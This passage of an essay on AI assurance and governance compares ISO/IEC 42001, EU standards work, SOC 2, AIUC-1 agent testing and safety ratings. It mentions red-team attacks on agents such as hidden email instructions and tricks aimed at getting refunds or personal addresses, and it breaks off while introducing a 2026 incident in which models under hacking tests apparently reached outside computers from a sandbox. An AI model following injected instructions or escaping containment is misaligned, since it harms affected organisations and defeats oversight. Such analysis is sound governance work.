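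Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental standard. Some had built the standard into daily work and others had done much less, but a buyer couldn't tell which from the certificate. The facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance.

The 20% reduction at certified workplaces is encouraging for only some AI risks. Injuries happen often, everybody agrees on what they are, and safety managers know a good deal about preventing them. A manager who reviews the figures each quarter can see whether a new machine guard worked. AI developers could learn in the same way from leaks of customer data or from wrong answers, which are also frequent, but catastrophes are too rare for developers to learn how to prevent them this way.

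### Who writes the standards

A joint committee of ISO and IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001. National standards bodies send experts to the committee, and many of these experts work for companies with an interest in the result. In the post announcing its own certificates, Oracle says the standard was "developed with Oracle's active participation".

Standards matter more in Europe because they can acquire legal force there. The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves the technical detail to standards. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is responsible for writing them. Once the European Commission formally recognises one of these standards, a company that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume the company meets the duties the standard covers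 unless they can show otherwise.

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55% of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. Consultancies have an interest in complicated standards, which give them more to advise on, much as personnel managers gained from complicated rules on dismissal. A headcount doesn't show who won the arguments, but people paid to attend meetings for years have an advantage over volunteers.

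The committee also missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025. The first standard, on how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls, appeared in July 2026. The committee can't make law, but its lateness helped to delay some of the EU's most demanding duties for high-risk systems, probably unintentionally. In the meantime, the EU had postponed those duties until 2027 and 2028, partly because companies had no standards to follow.

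An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company the presumption of conformity with the AI Act. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both ISO/IEC 42001 and the European standard, and notes that large ones can handle the duplicated work while small vendors may struggle to pay for consultants and auditors. The European standard has limited relevance to the most dangerous capabilities, because the AI Act deals with the most capable general-purpose models separately, through the Code of Practice.

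### In defence of the practitioners

People need to know how AI systems work to write useful rules for them, and most of the people who know are in the industry. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid*, gives examples of practices that companies popularised before governments adopted them. Model cards, which are short documents describing a model and its limits, appear in the text of the AI Act. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, appeared in an American executive order. Gupta also thinks a profession of AI auditors would help governments enforce later laws, and suggests that the state should accredit them.

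Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, an AI video company in London, told CEPA that "rigid, prescriptive regimes" struggle to keep up with the technology, while standards gave his firm some structure.

This defence is strong on technical questions. An engineer who has built a classifier knows how it can fail, and a committee without such people would write requirements that nobody could test. The defence is weaker on how much risk is acceptable, because the people who bear the risk are mostly not on the committee, and expertise in building models doesn't entitle anyone to decide for them. Gupta also gives an example of a company settling such matters alone. Meta disclosed the training data for its first LLaMA model but not for Llama 2, although it claimed Llama 2 was open-access.

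### A standing board for audit standards

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is a mistake to treat a standard as something a committee can finish. An audit standard suited to ChatGPT at its release in 2022 would have been badly out of date by the end of 2023, after the product had gained new models, images and other ways of using it. The contents of fixed tests can also leak into a model's training data and make the scores meaningless. Numerical limits give companies a reason to aim just below them, as the reported readings from Gujarat's chimneys illustrate.

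Their remedy is a permanent board that would keep revising the standards for AI audits. It would be modelled on the Financial Accounting Standards Board, which sets American accounting rules and issues guidance when companies find new ways to do business. The AI board would favour broad principles, supported by adaptable rules. It would involve developers, auditors, regulators and the public, including people harmed by AI systems.

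Like ISO/IEC 42001, they would have auditors examine how a company works as well as what it makes, but they would go much further. Auditors would examine training while it was under way, survey employees about safety, and check whether the company had a clear procedure for stopping development. They would also report serious problems that the developer fixed before release, because otherwise the public would not know how often such problems occur. Under ordinary certification, a company that corrects a major failure can receive the same certificate as a company that never had a major failure.

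Manheim and colleagues write that audits should establish facts and leave requirements to regulators, just as an auditor can find a company insolvent without the company having "failed" its audit. This is in tension with their proposal elsewhere that standards groups define tests models must pass, and that development or release halt if they don't. A board that only established facts would need somebody else to act on them, while a board that could halt a release would need legal power and developers would have much more reason to try to control it.

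They also leave the board's funding and structure to a coalition of developers, auditors, governments and international agencies, and accept that a board alone would not prevent industry capture. The board's independence would depend on these details. If developers paid for the board and held a majority of the seats, it might update its standards faster than JTC 21 without being any stricter. A levy on all developers, with no company able to withdraw its share, would at least resemble the arrangement that made it hard for a single plant to intimidate INPO.

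### ISO/IEC 42001 under the four tests

In announcing their certifications, Google Cloud and Anthropic did not mention delaying, changing or abandoning any product to qualify. They may have done so privately, but a company that wanted to show that it took the standard seriously would have had reason to mention it.

Certification takes staff time and money. It requires managers to say who is responsible for what, which helps in a company where nobody was responsible before. But it doesn't give those people the power to stop a launch, which the ethics teams of the early 2020s also lacked.

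The standard compares well with quality circles and TQM in durability, because an auditor returns every year and a company that lost its certificate might have to explain the loss to its largest customers. But the procedures that these pressures keep in place are ones the company chose and can sustain. A company racing a competitor could easily keep meeting the requirements, because they don't require it to slow down.

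The fall in injuries under OHSAS 18001 shows that a certificate of this kind can help. Nobody appears to have published a similar comparison of AI developers with and without ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. One would be possible for frequent failures such as data leaks, if both groups had to report them in the same way.

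## SOC 2 and AIUC-1: the market for product assurance

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how a company manages its AI work. A business about to give its customer records to a software seller has a narrower concern, whether the seller's service will leak them. In the United States, the usual reassurance is a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the seller's controls. In 2025 a start-up launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. The following year, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants joined the start-up in offering SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together.

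### What is in a SOC 2 report

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2). The criteria cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity", meaning whether the system processes data completely and correctly.

For a SOC 2 report, the seller describes its system and controls, and its managers assert that the description is fair and the controls suitable. An accountant then gives an opinion on both, according to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine. Only licensed accounting firms can issue the report, as Wisnieski (2026), writing on behalf of one such firm, points out in *SOC 2 Isn’t A Software Feature, It’s An Independent Attestation*.

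The criteria apply to the seller's own stated objectives, according to TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)*. A seller that promises to restore service within an hour of a breakdown therefore needs better backups than one that promises to do so within a day, but both can get a favorable opinion.

A Type I report covers the controls at one point in time, while a Type II report covers a period of at least six months, according to the audit firm KirkpatrickPrice. Suppose a seller has a rule that it closes departing employees' accounts within 24 hours. For a Type I report, the accountant would check that the rule and a way of carrying it out existed on, say, 30 June. For a Type II report, the accountant would check when the seller closed the accounts of a sample of people who left between January and June.

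A buyer who reads a SOC 2 Type II report can learn more from it than from an ISO certificate, because the accountant lists the tests and their results. For example, if the accountant found that 3 of 25 sampled former employees could still log in a week after leaving, the buyer can ask why.

### Why software sellers can hardly do without one

A SOC 2 report saves work for both the seller and its customers. If a seller has 200 business customers, and each would otherwise take up 30 hours of its staff's time with questionnaires and inspections, one report can replace most of those 6,000 hours. Once the seller's competitors have reports, a buyer can shortlist only sellers that have one. This is an example of what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive pressure.

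Most SOC 2 reports are private, so evidence of how widely they are used comes largely from people in the industry. In CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, the accounting body's head of research says most organisations already rely on SOC reports. Spending on audit preparation also suggests wide use. Sacra's investor report *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts the 2025 annual recurring revenue of Vanta, which sells software for preparing for SOC 2 audits, at about $220 million. Its competitor Drata had $98 million.

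### A test for AI agents

A company could have every SOC 2 control working and still sell an agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in an email. AIUC-1, the standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, addresses this kind of failure. It covers six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact.

AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman (2026), the firm that audited Anthropic for ISO/IEC 42001 and became the first authorised AIUC-1 auditor. For a customer-service agent, testers might pose as a customer and ask for someone else's address, or try to persuade the agent to give an unauthorised refund. An outside auditor also examines the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), another AIUC-1 auditor. AIUC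 then decides whether to issue the certificate, and tests the agent again every quarter. Frequent retesting matters because a seller can quickly change an agent's behaviour by giving it a new model or new instructions.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A seller's controls over a service | A company's management of its AI work | An individual agent or agent system |
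| Main evidence | Records and tests of controls | Interviews and samples of records | Attacks on the agent, plus code and logs |
| Who issues the result | An accounting firm | A certifier | AIUC |
| Who checks the assessor | Other accountants, through peer review | An accreditation body | AIUC |
| Repeat | A new report for each period | Yearly visits, full audit after three years | Quarterly tests |

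AIUC-1 comes closer than the other two to measuring whether a product is safe, because well-kept minutes can't make up for an agent that gives away the address. But neither Schellman's announcement nor Sensiba's gives the highest failure rate at which an agent can still pass, and a buyer would need that figure to know how much assurance the certificate provides.

AIUC also performs several roles that the ISO system keeps separate. It publishes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance. Sensiba earned its full accreditation by carrying out an audit while AIUC observed. This is a sensible check on Sensiba, but no accreditation body checks AIUC in this way.

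Schellman's role includes "certification guidance" as well as collecting evidence. The guidance does no harm if it only explains the process to a client. But in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece in Fortune, the firm's chief executive, Desai (2026), warns that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped to design the controls it is assessing. By that standard, Schellman's guidance would have to stop well short of helping clients design their controls.

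### The accountants join in

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. According to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026), they describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The two parts fit together well, since SOC 2 covers the company's controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent's behaviour. Desai calls the pairing promising, though Schellman sells this kind of work.

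The AICPA is also revising the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026). KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. If they do, the audit that sellers already buy every year could cover AI, which would probably spread some AI controls faster than any new certificate could.

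### Would an insurer be stricter than a certifier?

A certifier gets its fee whether or not the product later fails, but an insurer pays for the failure. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, a post about AIUC's latest fundraising, argues that an underwriter who prices the risk of jailbreaks and data leaks into a premium disciplines companies faster than any framework document. He writes that companies cannot deploy an agent if no one will insure it.

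The argument works best for losses that are frequent and moderate in size. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and its maker is insured for up to $10 million. The insurer expects to pay $100,000 a year. A $20,000 programme of tests and repairs that halves the risk would save the insurer $50,000, so it has good reason to require the programme or offer a discount for it. An insurer that skips the tests and charges too little will soon find out from its claims.

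Suppose the same policy also covers a disaster that would cost $50 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. The insurer would pay at most $10 million, so its expected cost from this risk is only $1,000 a year. Halving the risk would save society as a whole an expected $2.5 million a year, but only $500 of that would go to the insurer, so the $20,000 programme would be well worth its cost to society but not to the insurer.

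If an accident would cost *L*, the policy pays at most *M*, and a precaution cuts the yearly probability of an accident by *r*, the precaution saves society an average of *rL* a year and the insurer *r* times the smaller of *L* and *M*. The insurer's interest therefore matches the public's only when *L* is no more than *M*. Raising *M* helps, but only up to the amount the insurer is able to pay.

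Insurers also learn very little from rare losses. An insurer that charges far too little for a 1 in 10,000 risk will probably never find out, and meanwhile it will win customers from more careful competitors. Losses from AI may also occur together. If thousands of agents run on the same model, one newly discovered flaw could produce claims from all of their makers in the same week.

An insurer worried about such losses can exclude them from its policies, which protects the insurer but doesn't make any agent safer. Neely therefore advises chief executives to ask what the underwriter excluded.

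The insurer's incentive also depends on the law, because liability insurance pays only if the policyholder is liable. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that the United States has not settled who is liable for harm from frontier AI development, and that insurers are still deciding how much AI risk to cover. The mutual insurer that links nuclear plants' premiums to INPO's grades has worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, but AIUC has no comparable regulator to work with.

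AIUC's incentive to test strictly depends on who pays the claims. If AIUC pays them, lax tests cost it money. If it earns a commission by arranging policies for a larger insurer, its position is closer to an ordinary certifier's, at least until the insurer is no longer willing to bear the losses. Either way, AIUC is a young company that has just raised $40 million and needs to sign up many customers quickly, and failing a lot of them would slow its growth.

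### What the large accounting firms sell

In June 2025 Deloitte, EY and PwC were preparing to sell assurance for AI, according to the Financial Times' *Big Four Firms Race to Develop Audits for AI Products* (2025). They hoped their reputation in financial audits would win them work checking whether systems such as self-driving cars and cancer-detection programs perform as intended. The newspaper compared this opportunity to the firms' earlier paid work checking companies' environmental and social figures. The firms' interest in AI also resembles the total quality management (TQM) boom, which attracted generalist consultancies.

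PwC UK (2025) launched "Assurance for AI" the following month. The formal part of the service gives independent assurance "over relevant AI controls", and PwC distinguishes this from its existing work advising clients on AI risk. An opinion on controls covers less than the newspaper's examples suggest, because it need not cover how many cancers a detector catches.

According to Bramwell's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, KPMG's services include monitoring how agents behave. One of the firm's own agent systems holds an AIUC-1 certificate, and KPMG announced that it would join the consortium of more than 250 security leaders who help shape the standard. KPMG is therefore a seller of AI assurance, a customer of AIUC and an adviser on AIUC's rules.

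Nearly everyone in this market claims to be first at something, as Abrahamson's theory of management fashion predicts. PwC's American firm titled its announcement "PwC Launches First-to-Market Solution". KPMG says it is the first Big Four firm with an AIUC-1 certificate, and Fieldguide (2026), whose software accountants use in their audits, says it is the first AI platform for audit and advisory to have one. The claims may all be true, but they don't help a buyer who wants to know which service finds the most faults.

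There is little independent evidence of uptake. The Financial Times described plans, and CPA Canada said in 2025 that many accounting firms were still exploring AI assurance. There is better evidence that buyers have become more careful. In ACA Group's *86% of Financial Services Firms Use AI* (2026), a survey of 261 compliance professionals, 55% said their firms had tightened their checks on AI vendors, up from 43% a year earlier. Only 38% had a formal programme for testing AI outputs. Tighter checks could lead these firms to demand better tests, or simply to collect another certificate.

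### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) anonymously accused the start-up Delve of faking its customers' compliance. Delve sold software that was supposed to make SOC 2 and similar audits quick. DeepDelver alleged that the company fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The allegations cover 493 nearly identical reports, according to Sacra.

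Delve disputes the claims and says the reports looked alike because they used standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. IANS treated the allegations as unproven, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on them since.

Delve's explanation is plausible, because accountants do reuse wording, and similar reports alone don't prove that anybody invented the evidence. But if honest reports also look nearly identical, a buyer can't identify a dishonest one by reading it and has to trust the accountant.

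That trust was under strain before anyone accused Delve. In the February 2026 issue of the Journal of Accountancy, accountants warned that the push for high volumes of SOC work could reduce its quality and objectivity. The danger is real, although these accountants have an interest in discouraging cheap competitors. The Gujarat auditors would have lost money on an honest audit because the fee was below the cost of the work. Software can usefully reduce that cost by collecting evidence automatically, but it can also hide the fact that nobody examined the evidence.

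The AICPA planned to expand its oversight of peer reviews involving SOC 2 from June 2026, according to CertPro, a compliance vendor. In a peer review, accountants from another firm check samples of an accountant's work. Closer checks would make careless auditors more likely to be caught. Because of the earlier warnings, it is hard to tell how much the Delve affair influenced the AICPA's decision.

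Buyers also have a reason to examine reports more closely. IANS notes that companies that relied on a worthless report may be held liable. A buyer who expects to share the loss is more likely to pay for a thorough audit, or at least to ask who the auditor was.

### Agents in use and models in training

SOC 2 and AIUC-1 apply to products that businesses buy, while frontier safety policies mainly address dangers that can arise before a product exists.

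A law firm might buy a contract-review agent whose maker rents the underlying model from a frontier developer. AIUC-1 tests could show whether the agent leaks one client's files to another. They may also cover some harm to people outside the firm, since AIUC-1 has a heading for societal impact. But attacking the finished agent can't show whether the frontier developer tested its next model properly, or who could have stopped the training.

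An auditor would need far more access to answer those questions. *A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article on accountants as evaluators of AI, notes that developers rarely let outsiders check whether their software is reliable and secure. Product testers can do a good deal without that access, which makes their service easier to sell.

Product assurance could still influence frontier developers indirectly. If agents built on one model keep failing assurance tests because the model follows hidden instructions, the companies that make them can switch to another developer's model, and the first developer loses sales until it fixes the problem. This pressure favours models that resist manipulation, which is also an aim of frontier safety policies. It does not discourage a developer from building a model that is dangerously good at hacking, as long as the model behaves well for customers.

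### SOC 2 and AIUC-1 under the four tests

The announcements of AIUC-1 certificates cover agents that passed, and don't mention any seller delaying an agent or removing a profitable feature to qualify. Some sellers must have fixed faults that the tests exposed, but there is no public evidence of how much they gave up.

Companies have spent money on SOC 2, much of it on accountants and compliance software. SOC 2 has probably also given security staff at software companies more influence, because they can tell a reluctant manager that a large customer will read about a missing control. This is more leverage than the AI ethics teams of the early 2020s had, but it applies only to what customers ask about.

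SOC 2 has lasted because a seller who gives it up may lose customers. But the Delve allegations suggest that sellers can keep getting SOC 2 reports even as less work goes into them. AIUC-1 has existed only since 2025, and its quarterly tests will become a real commitment when a well-known agent fails one and AIUC has to decide whether to withdraw the certificate.

AIUC is unusually well placed to measure whether certification reduces failures, because it tests agents repeatedly and sells insurance against their failures. It could compare insurance claims on certified agents with those on similar uncertified agents, allowing for the likelihood that careful companies seek certification first. If the stricter test works, publishing that comparison would give buyers a reason to prefer it.

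## Safety ratings and press coverage of AI developers

Anyone can rate an AI developer without its permission, whereas a software seller chooses when to buy a SOC 2 report and from whom. The main ratings come from nonprofits and university researchers, who don't lose a client when they give a harsh grade. But they also have no contract that entitles them to internal information, so they mostly work from what the developer has chosen to publish. They rely on journalists to make a bad grade embarrassing.

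### How the three ratings work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators within each domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

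Because the six domains count equally, an indicator tends to matter more in a domain with fewer indicators. The "existential safety" domain, which covers plans to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, has four indicators, while "information sharing" has ten. If an expert weights the indicators within each domain equally, each existential safety indicator makes up 1/24 of the overall score and each information sharing indicator makes up 1/60.

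SaferAI, another nonprofit, grades only companies' published frontier safety policies. Its researchers, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), scored twelve policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries. The best policy scored 34%. METR had recorded which elements each policy contained, whereas SaferAI also judged how good those elements were.

The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in the safety frameworks section of its own ratings, though its own experts assign the scores. Because of this overlap, if both ratings of a company's framework are low, they are weaker evidence that the framework is weak than two fully independent ratings would be.

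The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, asks 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, such as how much computing power it used to train its flagship model. Each yes earns one point. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had two people score each answer separately, and the two scorers agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then correct the record or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

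| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI's ratings | Transparency Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edition | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Subject | Practices, policies and some outcomes | Published safety policies | Disclosure |
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Weights | Experts decide within domains, and domains count equally | Set for each criterion | One point per indicator |
| Top score | Anthropic, 2.66 out of 4.3 | 34% | IBM, 95 out of 100 |

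### Anthropic's C+

Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index with a C+. The institute uses the American grade scale, on which a C+ is worth 2.3 points and a B is worth 3.0.

| Domain | Grade | Points | What the experts thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | 2.3 | Strong tests of whether models can automate AI research, but no independent audit |
| Current harms | B− | 2.7 | Good benchmark results, but "questionable military engagements" |
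| Safety frameworks | B− | 2.7 | The most detailed framework, undermined by the retreat from the pause |
| Existential safety | D+ | 1.3 | A sensible plan, but "entirely inadequate" |
| Governance and accountability | B | 3.0 | One of only two companies with a published whistleblowing policy |
| Information sharing | B+ | 3.3 | The only company to publish both its models' standing instructions and a description of how they should behave |

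These points average 2.55, not 2.66, because the institute averages the underlying scores before it converts them to letters. It also seems to round the letters down, since 2.66 became a C+ although it is much closer to a B−. Another quarter of a point in any one domain would have given Anthropic a B−.

OpenAI also fell just below a grade boundary. Its score slipped from 2.31 in the winter edition to 2.28, a trivial difference, but its grade dropped from C+ to C. The institute's text still lists a C+ for OpenAI in one place.

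Averaging also lets a company offset a poor plan with good paperwork. A reader mainly worried about losing control of advanced AI would learn more from Anthropic's D+ in that domain than from its overall C+, and would see less difference between Anthropic and OpenAI, which also got a D+ there.

### Transparency rose and then fell

In the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), ten companies averaged 37 out of 100. The average rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to 41 in 2025.

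The rise in scores partly reflects a change of method. The first edition relied on information that was already public, while for the second, companies were asked to write a report addressing every indicator. Fourteen did so, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures accounted for about half of the points received by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used in training. Other disclosures were easier to make. Some companies, for example, clarified that they didn't use human labour to create training data.

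The researchers approached 23 companies for 2025, but only seven wrote reports. One company that declined said its team was too busy. Scores fell by 14 points at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. AI21 Labs disclosed its training energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

However, the 2025 edition was also harder to score well on. Only nine of the 100 indicators were unchanged, and 55 were new. Earlier editions gave a point for a loose description of what a model could do, but now a company had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. The nine unchanged indicators can account for at most 9 points of the 17-point fall, so at least 8 points came from new or changed indicators. The researchers also added companies with low scores, such as xAI, which got 14. The figures therefore can't show how much less open the industry became, though AI21 Labs' silence about energy was a real loss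 of openness.

### Looking for a change that a rating caused

Wan and colleagues believe the Index changed some companies' routines. They report that companies set up internal processes in 2024 to prepare their disclosures. They also credit the 2025 edition with prompting new disclosures about how companies protect their models' weights from theft. Eight of the 13 companies now describe these protections. An earlier study found that, of 16 companies that had promised the White House they would secure their weights, 11 had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

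This account comes from the raters, who have a stake in it. No developer appears to have said publicly that it adopted a safety practice because of a rating. The Index has had little visible effect on disclosures that might help a competitor. For example, Anthropic scored 0% for disclosure about computing power in both 2023 and 2025.

A company can also please a rater without changing its practices. Answering the Future of Life Institute's survey is one of the 37 indicators the institute uses to rate companies. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, welcomed the participation of five leading companies that winter as a win for transparency. In 2026 xAI failed to answer the survey for the first time and fell from fourth place to seventh. Not answering can't have helped, but the experts had more serious complaints, including that people had used xAI's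 Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

Meta rose from sixth to fourth after it published a fuller safety framework. The grade may have encouraged Meta, but the Future of Life Institute, which gave the grade, links the new frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States. Meta had also changed its AI leadership.

Companies did not address the most demanding criticisms. Reviewers for the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) said that companies lacked measurable thresholds and independent oversight, and they repeated these criticisms the following summer. By then, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier commitments to pause.

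Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle of the 2025 Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little to gain from an excellent one. If so, a rating mainly puts pressure on companies near the bottom.

### Poor ratings for polluters

Research on pollution supports this idea. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied the environmental ratings that the agency KLD sold to socially responsible investors. KLD had started rating many more American companies, which had not asked to be rated, so the researchers could compare companies that received a poor first rating with companies that received a better one or none.

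They measured the companies' later performance by emissions of toxic chemicals, which American plants must report to the government. The companies with poor ratings improved more than the others. The difference came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and from those with cheap ways to improve. Companies with unusually bad records might have cleaned up anyway, and the comparison reduces this problem but can't eliminate it.

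The result is encouraging because the companies cut pollution and didn't just describe it better. But KLD's customers could sell a polluter's shares, and the companies that responded most had regulators to worry about or easy improvements available. An AI developer can easily publish a whistleblowing policy after a bad grade, but it would find it much harder to promise to stop training a model while its rivals continue. If the same pattern held, a bad grade would have much less effect on that decision.

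### When reporters notice something missing

A news story can pressure a company much faster than a twice-yearly grade. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day. He said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and had already begun to revise its exit paperwork. Within a week, OpenAI was telling former employees it would release them from the promise.

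Days after the story appeared, OpenAI released people who had left long before from their non-disparagement agreements, and Altman responded to the story directly. OpenAI may well have been revising the forms for new leavers, but that doesn't explain why it released earlier ones. This is good evidence that the reporting caused the change. The change mattered for safety because former employees are among the few people who can describe a developer's practices from the inside. But the practice continued in the industry, and two years later the Future of Life Institute's experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

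The effect of press coverage is less clear in Google's case. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. When TechCrunch reported this in early April, Google replied that the release was experimental and that it would publish a card once the model became generally available. It published the card in mid-April, two months before general availability, so the coverage probably sped up publication. But Google had planned to publish a card eventually, and experts told TechCrunch that the card contained little about safety, so the coverage may have affected its timing more than its content.

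The evidence for press influence is weaker in xAI's case. In May 2025, TechCrunch reported that the company had missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework, and xAI published one in August. The three-month delay weakens the link to the article, and in the meantime xAI had agreed to sign the safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice, which requires a framework. The Code explains the publication at least as well as the article does.

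Each of the three stories was about a document, which a company can fix quickly. A reporter can easily check whether a model card exists, but would need inside sources to find out whether anyone acted on the tests it describes.

### What makes a good story

Press coverage of AI safety ratings tends to favour bad news, whereas business magazines once praised quality circles too warmly. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, led with the companies that had earned some of the worst possible grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with broken commitments, arguably the most important finding, then gave the grades and changes in rank.

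A single letter grade is easy to report and makes rivals easy to compare, which is useful for embarrassing a developer. But it doesn't show that OpenAI lost its C+ because of where a grade boundary fell, and readers rarely learn that the institute could not check most of the companies' claims. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

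Press reports can also get details wrong. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, a story from the news agency AFP, swapped the ranks of Z.ai, which was fifth in the Index, and DeepSeek, which was eighth. It also described all nine companies as failing on existential threats, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had received a D+ or a D. The mistake about existential threats hardly changes the overall picture, but the ranking error makes Z.ai, which answered the survey, look worse than DeepSeek, which didn't.

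The institute in turn uses investigative journalism to learn about practices that companies haven't disclosed. This makes its grades better informed, but a company can lose marks because reporters happened to investigate it, while a less newsworthy company with the same problem may lose none.

Slow safety work inside an AI developer rarely makes news. For example, if engineers spent a year limiting which employees could copy a model's weights, journalists might have nothing to report even if the work prevented a disaster.

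### Do ratings measure safety or disclosure?

These ratings arguably reward companies for publishing documents, whether or not their models are safe, and the Transparency Index does so openly. IBM scored 95 while Anthropic and OpenAI were in the middle group, but this does not show that IBM would handle a dangerous model better. IBM sells mainly to businesses, and companies that do so consistently disclosed more than those focused on consumers.

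The objection is more damaging to the Future of Life Institute's Index, because the institute claims to grade safety practices. The institute admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that doesn't disclose good ones. It has to assume that official reports are truthful, and it can't assess how much companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose this.

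Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the Index doesn't suit its way of developing models. Mistral lets users download and modify some of its models, so a filter on the company's own servers would protect less than it would at Anthropic. That is a fair reason to judge Mistral's safeguards differently, but it hardly justifies having no safety framework. The institute's president also says his team contacted the company many times without getting a reply to the survey.

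The institute can partly answer the broader objection. One of its domains covers model performance on safety benchmarks and whether companies have caused documented harm, and its survey lets companies describe good private practices. Wan and colleagues argue that outsiders need disclosure before they can hold a company to account. They also doubt that secrecy is always necessary, because Anthropic and Google described their protections against theft in enough detail to earn the point for disclosing them, even though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

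These replies justify measuring disclosure, but disclosure still doesn't measure safety. Benchmarks measure only some of the dangers, and one expert on the institute's panel called that domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". A developer that successfully hid a serious risk could still get a better grade than one that reported it.

The institute also campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI. One indicator in its ratings is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could have careful safety practices and still reject that policy, so a rater that wanted to measure practices alone would drop the indicator.

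### Ratings and press coverage under the four tests

No developer is known to have delayed a model because of a poor safety grade. When OpenAI released former employees from their promises not to criticize the company, it gave up the ability to use their shares to keep them quiet.

Companies have assigned staff to write reports for the Transparency Index and answer surveys, but there is no sign that this work gave safety teams more authority. The Future of Life Institute has urged OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. That would be a substantial transfer of authority, but the leaders still had this power in the summer of 2026.

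Participation in the Transparency Index halved in a year, which suggests that many companies saw little harm in dropping out. It is harder for a company to withdraw a document it has published under pressure, but it can publish the next one late or with little detail.

Researchers could compare polluters' ratings with their later emissions. A similar study of AI developers would need a measure the rater doesn't control, such as how often outside testers get past a model's safeguards, and a comparison group of unrated developers. Raters already cover all of the best-known developers, so that comparison may never be possible.

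## The 2026 testing incidents: what made the developers reorganise

As far as anyone knows, no developer has delayed a model over a poor safety grade. But in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped work as soon as they found signs that their models had been reaching other organisations' computers. This suggests a rival explanation for safety reforms: accidents make developers change, and intermediaries influence only how they do so. The American nuclear industry, for example, founded INPO after Three Mile Island.

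### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a research prototype that it didn't intend to release. It gave the models exercises from a collection called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because they would have hidden how much the models could do.

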